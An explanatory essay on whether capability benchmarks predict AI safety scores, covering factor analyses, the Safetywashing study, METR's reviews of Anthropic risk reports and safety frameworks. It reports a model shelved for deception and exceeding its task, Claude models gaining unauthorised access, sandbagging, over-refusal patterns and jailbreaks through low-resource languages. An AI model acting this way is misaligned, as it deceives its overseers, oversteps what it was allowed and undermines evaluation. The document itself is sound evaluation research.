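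Kearns tried this on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The data were the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. One covered simple tasks such as counting objects, another covered tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the smallest covered tasks that mostly the largest models could do, such as tracking shuffled objects.

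Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion that disappears once the analysis includes size. But it seems that adjusting the scores broke up the factor, and that including size had little effect. When Kearns used the adjusted scores but left size out, the three largest factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The new factors also still rise with size.

The structured model fitted slightly worse than the same model without size, but it did better on two measures that penalise complexity. Kearns also held out each task in turn and used the lowest 80% of scores on it to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the scaling law based on compressed scores and 3.56 for size alone. The gap between 1.16 and 1.47 isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task.

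Model size explains part of the correlation between the 19 tasks in Kearns's thesis, but far from all of it. After Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. None of the tasks tests safety, so the thesis can't show whether the same is true of safety scores.

### Two dimensions without labels

In September 2026, *BenchMIRT*, from the American research institute Ai2, analysed reasoning and safety benchmarks together, using a form of item response theory that allows for more than one ability. It used the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks, including GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, test general reasoning, and the other ten test safety.

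Ai2's program found two dominant dimensions without information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. Ai2 called them general reasoning and safety because reasoning benchmarks mostly aligned with the first and tests of harmful requests mostly aligned with the second. Ai2 found the same two dimensions each time it repeated the analysis from scratch. This is good evidence that the two kinds of test mostly measure different things, at least in this group of models, although several safety benchmarks didn't fit the pattern.

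BBQ, a test of social bias, aligned much more strongly with reasoning than with safety. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model may get it wrong because it assumes old people can't use phones or because it loses track of who did what, so a low score can reflect either bias or poor reading comprehension.

WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A safety suite scores it in reverse, so a model gains points by refusing or answering incorrectly. Ai2 found that models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower, as we would expect if better models simply have more knowledge. A model that picked at random among four options would be wrong 75% of the time and would look fairly safe. A high score can therefore mean either that the developer suppressed the knowledge or that the model never had it.

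Some prompts in WildJailbreak are *jailbreaks*, which try to trick a model into helping with something harmful. Others look suspicious but are harmless, and the model should answer them. Ai2 found that the jailbreaks aligned more with safety and the harmless prompts more with reasoning, presumably because a model has to understand a request to see that it is harmless. An average over both kinds hides this difference. If the two kinds are equally common, a model that refuses every prompt and a model that answers every prompt both score 50%.

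Results on OR-Bench-Hard, another test of harmless prompts, suggest a different explanation. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Performance on the two kinds of test correlated at around −0.7. This looks more like general strictness than weak reasoning. But the study included no reasoning benchmarks, so it could not have detected a link with reasoning, and both explanations could be partly true.

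Even a benchmark made up only of harmful requests can measure more than one ability. HarmBench includes direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Ai2 found that the copyright questions were much less aligned with safety than the rest. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, with 81 models and 398 HarmBench questions. They hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the others. Assigning each model separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests predicted the hidden responses better than assigning it any single ability.

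Stewart and colleagues' explanation is that reproducing lyrics depends mostly on whether the model memorised them, so a model that doesn't know the song can pass without any inclination to refuse. Removing the copyright questions didn't fully solve the problem, though, because assuming separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still gave slightly better predictions than assuming a single ability.

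### The safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had already reported some of these patterns in a comparison of safety benchmarks with general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The paper combined 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, into one score by taking the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. It then measured how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. The table gives some of the correlations, with every benchmark oriented so that a higher score means safer.

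| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Expert questions, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| BBQ, with evidence | Using the evidence in the text | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks | −0.31 |
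| BBQ, ambiguous | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A typical capability benchmark would have a correlation of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71) with the combined score, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were almost as closely correlated with that score as the benchmarks used to calculate it. The lower correlations are less certain. With 26 models, the true correlation for Discrim-Eval could be anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.6.

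The two BBQ rows help explain Ai2's finding. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't give enough information to answer, and the model should say so, while the text of the other questions contains the answer. More capable models did better on the questions that contain the answer but somewhat worse on the ambiguous ones. BBQ includes the answerable questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, yet Ren and colleagues found developers reporting scores on the answerable questions as a measure of safety.

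The choice of metric can have the same effect. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both judge their own reliability perfectly, so their calibration error is zero. The *Brier score*, another common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For the stronger model it is

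0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

and for the weaker one it is 0.24. A lower score is better, so the stronger model seems to know its limits better when it is only more accurate. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error.

A company could train a larger model, report its higher scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and announce that the new model is safer without having done any safety research. The models in the study are old now, and the correlations may have changed, but Ai2's much larger analysis from 2026 found the same links between reasoning and both BBQ and WMDP.

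### Safety that depends on ability

Scores on a safety benchmark can correlate with capability because the safety property being measured does too. A model that gives advice on drug doses is safer if it makes fewer mistakes, and a model that recognises a disguised request for malware is more likely to refuse it. Removing the influence of reasoning from such a test would leave out part of what makes a model safe.

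Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They write that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores closely track capability, the property will probably improve as models do. They advise safety researchers to work on other problems, since developers will make progress on this one anyway. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that accompanied the paper, makes the same recommendation.

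The disagreement is therefore mostly about how a score will be used. A hospital choosing a model wants one that makes few dangerous errors, and has no reason to care whether the low error rate comes from safety training or a larger network. Someone judging whether the safety training worked should compare the model with others of similar capability. If models as capable as this one typically score 88% on truthfulness, a score of 85% is no evidence that the training helped, even if the previous model scored 70%.

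Greater ability doesn't make a model safer in every respect. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves in text adventure games. Scores on MACHIAVELLI had a correlation of −0.50 with capability, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse. Knowing that an action is wrong evidently didn't ensure that a model avoided it. Greater knowledge can also make a model more useful to someone who wants to cause harm, a risk that WMDP is meant to measure.

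A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety test is good. A benchmark that scored models at random would have no correlation with capability, but it would measure nothing. A safety test also needs convergent validity, meaning that its results agree with those of other tests of the same property.

### What the dimensions depend on

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks can't be validated against one another in the usual way because they cover different harms. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues support this with an analysis of eight safety benchmarks, in which they found three factors that they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Ai2's single safety dimension may look unified partly because the analysis also had to account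 for thousands of reasoning questions.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the names of their factors only summarise which benchmarks go together. The names are open to doubt because the groups match how the benchmarks are graded. Language models grade all four tests in the strictness group, a program that searches for particular phrases grades both tests in the contextual-harm group, and smaller specialised models grade both in the truthfulness group. AdvBench, which is graded by phrase search, consists of harmful requests, yet it was grouped with a health benchmark instead of with HarmBench. Some apparent differences in ability may therefore come from the grading methods.

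The results also depend on which models are tested. Stewart and colleagues wanted to study four sets of harmful requests, but nearly every model passed nearly every question in three of them. Questions that every model passes can't reveal a dimension, however important the behaviour they test. There are also few models compared with the number of questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions and found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and question estimates when the models are few or their abilities don't follow a bell curve. BenchMIRT has 100 models, so its estimates for each question rest on at most 100 responses, many of them probably from closely related models.

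Even with unlimited data, the answers wouldn't determine what to call the dimensions. Suppose we replace reasoning (θ₁) and safety (θ₂) with their sum, *u* = θ₁ + θ₂, and their difference, *v* = θ₁ − θ₂. Then

*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ = ((*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2)*u* + ((*a*₁ − *a*₂)/2)*v*

Both versions predict exactly the same answers. Researchers prefer "reasoning" and "safety" because most questions then depend mainly on one of the two, which makes the result easier to interpret. To show that a dimension is an ability, they would need other evidence, such as successful predictions about behaviour outside the tests.

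These correlations also compare different models, so they don't show whether reasoning affects safety within a single model. Developers may have improved reasoning and safety training over the same years, in which case the scores would rise together even if neither affected the other. Correlations can also miss a real dependence. If every model in the group reasons well enough to understand the requests, differences in reasoning won't predict refusals, even though each refusal depends on that understanding. An experiment on a single model would be more informative. For example, a tester could change only the reasoning effort, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra, and see whether the model's answers to the same safety questions change.

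## What can a reasoning score settle before a safety evaluation?

Testers usually know a new model's reasoning scores before they examine it for safety. These scores can help them decide which dangerous abilities to look for, check that the model can follow a safety test, and argue that it is too weak to cause a particular harm. Each use depends on assumptions that the score doesn't support.

### Deciding which dangers to test for

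The first use depends on an inference like this one:

> This model reasons much better than earlier ones. So it may be able to help with a serious cyberattack, and we should test whether it can.

The missing premise is that cyberattacks draw on the kind of reasoning the benchmark measures. This doesn't need to be well established. A loose correlation between reasoning and hacking is enough, because the conclusion is only that a test is worth running. If the test costs $100,000 and overlooking the ability could cause $100 million of damage, the test is worthwhile even if it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the damage.

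Skipping a safety evaluation because of a low reasoning score is much riskier. It is justified only if the dangerous ability requires good reasoning, and often it doesn't. Some hazards depend mostly on knowledge, which WMDP tests. A small model trained on one hazardous subject could be dangerous in that subject even if it fails at arithmetic.

General benchmarks are most useful for assessing broad dangers, such as the automation of AI research and development, which could make models improve faster than people can make them safe. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, assessed this danger in Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR (2026) used the model's scores on 212 benchmarks as one of its main sources. Anthropic supplied the scores, along with answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests itself, including one of conceptual argument and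 a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

Benchmarks can also show how fast models are improving, but even an index built from many of them leaves considerable doubt about the pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

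Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires a more specific measure. In an *uplift trial*, some people attempt a relevant task with the model's help and others without it. If 20% succeed without the model and 35% with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A GPQA score can't replace this comparison, because it doesn't show what a novice could do with the model or could have found on the web without it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives worrying results in such trials as one reason for the company's strong biological safeguards.

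### Checking that a model understands the test

A safety test is informative only if the model understands what it is doing. Suppose a tester asks a model to free up disk space, and one of the largest files is a log people use to monitor the model. If the model leaves the log alone, it may respect oversight, or it may not have realised what the file was for.

> The model left the log alone. Because it scores well on reasoning benchmarks, it must have understood what the log was for, so it chose not to interfere with monitoring.

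This inference needs at least two more premises. The model must have understood this particular situation, and it must behave the same way when it isn't being tested. A general reasoning score gives some support to the first premise but none to the second.

It's better to check understanding using the test's own files. In a separate conversation, the tester can describe them and ask which one people use to monitor the model. Suppose the model answers correctly 60% of the time and deletes the log in 10 of 200 test runs. If it understood the log's purpose in the same share of test runs, and all ten deletions came from those, it deleted the log in 10 of about 120 informative runs, or 8.3%, compared with 5% of all runs. The tester can also give the model explicit permission to delete the log. If the model still can't delete it, the earlier runs in which it left the log alone are weak evidence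 of restraint.

Better reasoning can also weaken the second premise, because a model that understands a scenario well may notice that it's a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

Sometimes the tester is mistaken about the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that reasoned perfectly from what it had been told would have concluded that the systems weren't real.

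The incidents are therefore ambiguous evidence about what Claude would do if it knew the targets were real. They don't clear Claude of blame either, since a careful agent might have noticed signs that the instructions were wrong. According to Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints Mowshowitz lists, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration was the best explanation, but later backed away from the letter.

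### Arguing that a model is too weak

The most ambitious use of a low score is to argue that a model can't cause a given harm, whatever its intentions. The full argument has four premises:

1. The model did badly on the test.
2. The test conditions allowed it to do its best.
3. Any model able to cause the harm would have done well.
4. Neither the model nor the tools around it will improve enough to change this while people are using it.

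A reasoning score establishes only the first. The third is especially doubtful for general benchmarks, because a model that fails most of Humanity's Last Exam could still write working malware.

A test can support the third premise if its task is easier than causing the harm and a necessary step towards it. For example, a model that can't find a well-known flaw in a short program is unlikely to find an unknown one in a bank's systems. To show that a model *is* dangerous, the tester needs a task about as hard as causing the harm, so one test will rarely serve both purposes well.

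The second premise fails if the prompt is unclear or the model lacks tools that a real user would have. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much the set-up can matter. A model may also underperform on purpose, so even a well-designed test can underestimate its ability.

The fourth premise can fail even if the developer never changes the model. Better harnesses raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games several times over, so an assessment based on the first score would soon have been outdated.

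A tester can also miss a dangerous ability by chance. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of independent attempts, a tester who runs it 30 times has a 21% chance of seeing no successes, but an attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one. This matters most when the attacker can tell which attempt worked and failed attempts do the attacker little harm, as with many attacks on software.

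### Thresholds in company frameworks and the EU code

AI companies use capability evidence in their safety frameworks mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They set capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would lead the company to take further steps. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

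Anthropic's August report covers an updated threshold for automating AI R&D and another for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. Calvin complains that the company's current policy dropped its commitment to slow or stop development on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

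The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, companies normally define risk tiers by what the model can do, including at least one tier it hasn't reached. They can add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. They must also leave a safety margin in case the tests brought out too little of the model's ability or the model improves later. This addresses the second and fourth premises directly, but companies choose the size of the margin.

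Under the code, a company can do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed thoroughly. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.

This use of a low score is easier to defend than most, because the claim is only that the new model is no more capable than a model whose risks are already known. But it works only if the benchmark isn't saturated. The code also requires that no other known difference between the models would increase the risk.

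### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports show how an argument from inability weakens as models improve. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D. The model had already saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to show that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

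In May, METR (2026) found this evidence inadequate. Its objections included the small sample, the wording of the questions, and a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a no. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it, which put the third premise in doubt too. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field.

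METR's own tests were also becoming too easy. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The model's failures were still informative. For instance, it misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in open-ended research. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced projects lasting several weeks. It based this conclusion on the model's weaknesses and the general trend, because the test scores alone could no longer support it.

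Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers don't want) from "very low" to "low". The case for this estimate combines claims about what models can do secretly, whether they are misaligned, and whether Anthropic would prevent the resulting harm.

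In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

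For a misaligned model to cause a given harm, it must be able to, it must try, and the safeguards must fail. This table uses invented probabilities to show why it matters which part of the safety case the conclusion depends on most.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is able to cause the harm | 2% | 90% |
| Tries to, if able | 20% | 20% |
| Gets past the safeguards, if it tries | 30% | 30% |
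| All three | 0.12% | 5.4% |

The risk grows 45-fold even though the model is no more inclined to cause harm and the safeguards are just as good. To keep the risk at 0.12%, the developer would have to reduce the product of the other two probabilities by a factor of 45. This may be even harder in practice, because a more capable model could also be better at getting past safeguards.

By November, METR had a similar concern about automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much more access for this review, but readers can't check all of its reasoning. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that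 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Faster progress also makes any such assessment go out of date sooner. If models were expected to reach a dangerous level in 12 months at the old rate of progress, they would get there in a little over six months at 1.9 times that rate, or about eight and a half months at the lower estimate of 1.4 times.

When a model passes every available test, testers can no longer use the results to argue that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but they haven't shown that it could cause one. They need harder tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Until better tests exist, the safety case has to rest on evidence about the model's behaviour and its safeguards, which Jurkovic and colleagues considered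 the weaker part of Anthropic's case.

### Capable models that fail safety tests

High reasoning scores aren't evidence of good intentions, because a model needs to reason well both to help people and to deceive them. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. But OpenAI's tests found high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

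A mathematics benchmark wouldn't have revealed either problem, because each item tells the model exactly what to do and the marker checks only whether the answer is right. A model can go beyond the task once it has tools and some freedom, and this becomes more serious as the model gets better at working alone. Capable models don't necessarily behave this way, though. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and had presumably met the company's safety bar.

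Reasoning scores also can't show what safeguards a model has. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The two should score about the same on an algebra test, but Fable may block a request for help with an attack when Mythos would answer it.

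Testers need to know whether a model's safeguards were on when it earned a score. If Fable's safeguards block some questions in a biology test and the grader counts these as wrong, the score will understate what the underlying model can do. Testers usually switch the safeguards off to measure dangerous abilities, which Anthropic says is standard in cybersecurity evaluations. They then need to test the released product separately, with its safeguards on.

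They also need to repeat the safeguard test. The August report revealed that one of Anthropic's classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, had left a gap in the company's chemical and biological safeguards for eleven months before the company noticed. The gap would not have changed the underlying model's reasoning scores.

### From English to other languages

Most of the scores in this debate come from tests in English, but they can support some conclusions about other languages. If a model can explain a dangerous procedure in English, a Swahili speaker with a translation program can probably get the same help, so failure in Swahili is weak evidence that the model can't help Swahili speakers. A test of the most harm a model could do should therefore use the language in which it performs best, which will usually be English.

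Ordinary competence carries over less reliably across languages. Llama 3.3 70B did far worse on Uzor and colleagues' multiple-choice questions in Igbo than in English, and most of the drop came when the instructions were in Igbo too. The instructions may matter more for safety testing, because a model that can't follow them may appear to behave well or badly by accident. A good reasoning score in English doesn't show that the model understood a scenario in Igbo, so testers should check understanding again in each language.

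Refusals can also depend on the language of the request. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into other languages and translated the answers back into English. GPT-4 gave harmful help on fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. When the researchers tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, GPT-4 gave harmful help in at least one of the four languages for 79% of the requests, though four attempts naturally succeed more often than one.

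GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures don't describe current models, but they show that a model can be capable enough to give harmful help in a language where its safety training hardly works. A developer claiming that a model is safe in Zulu has to run the safety test in Zulu. Zulu speakers also need to check at least some of the grading, because judge models miss a lot in other languages and cultures.
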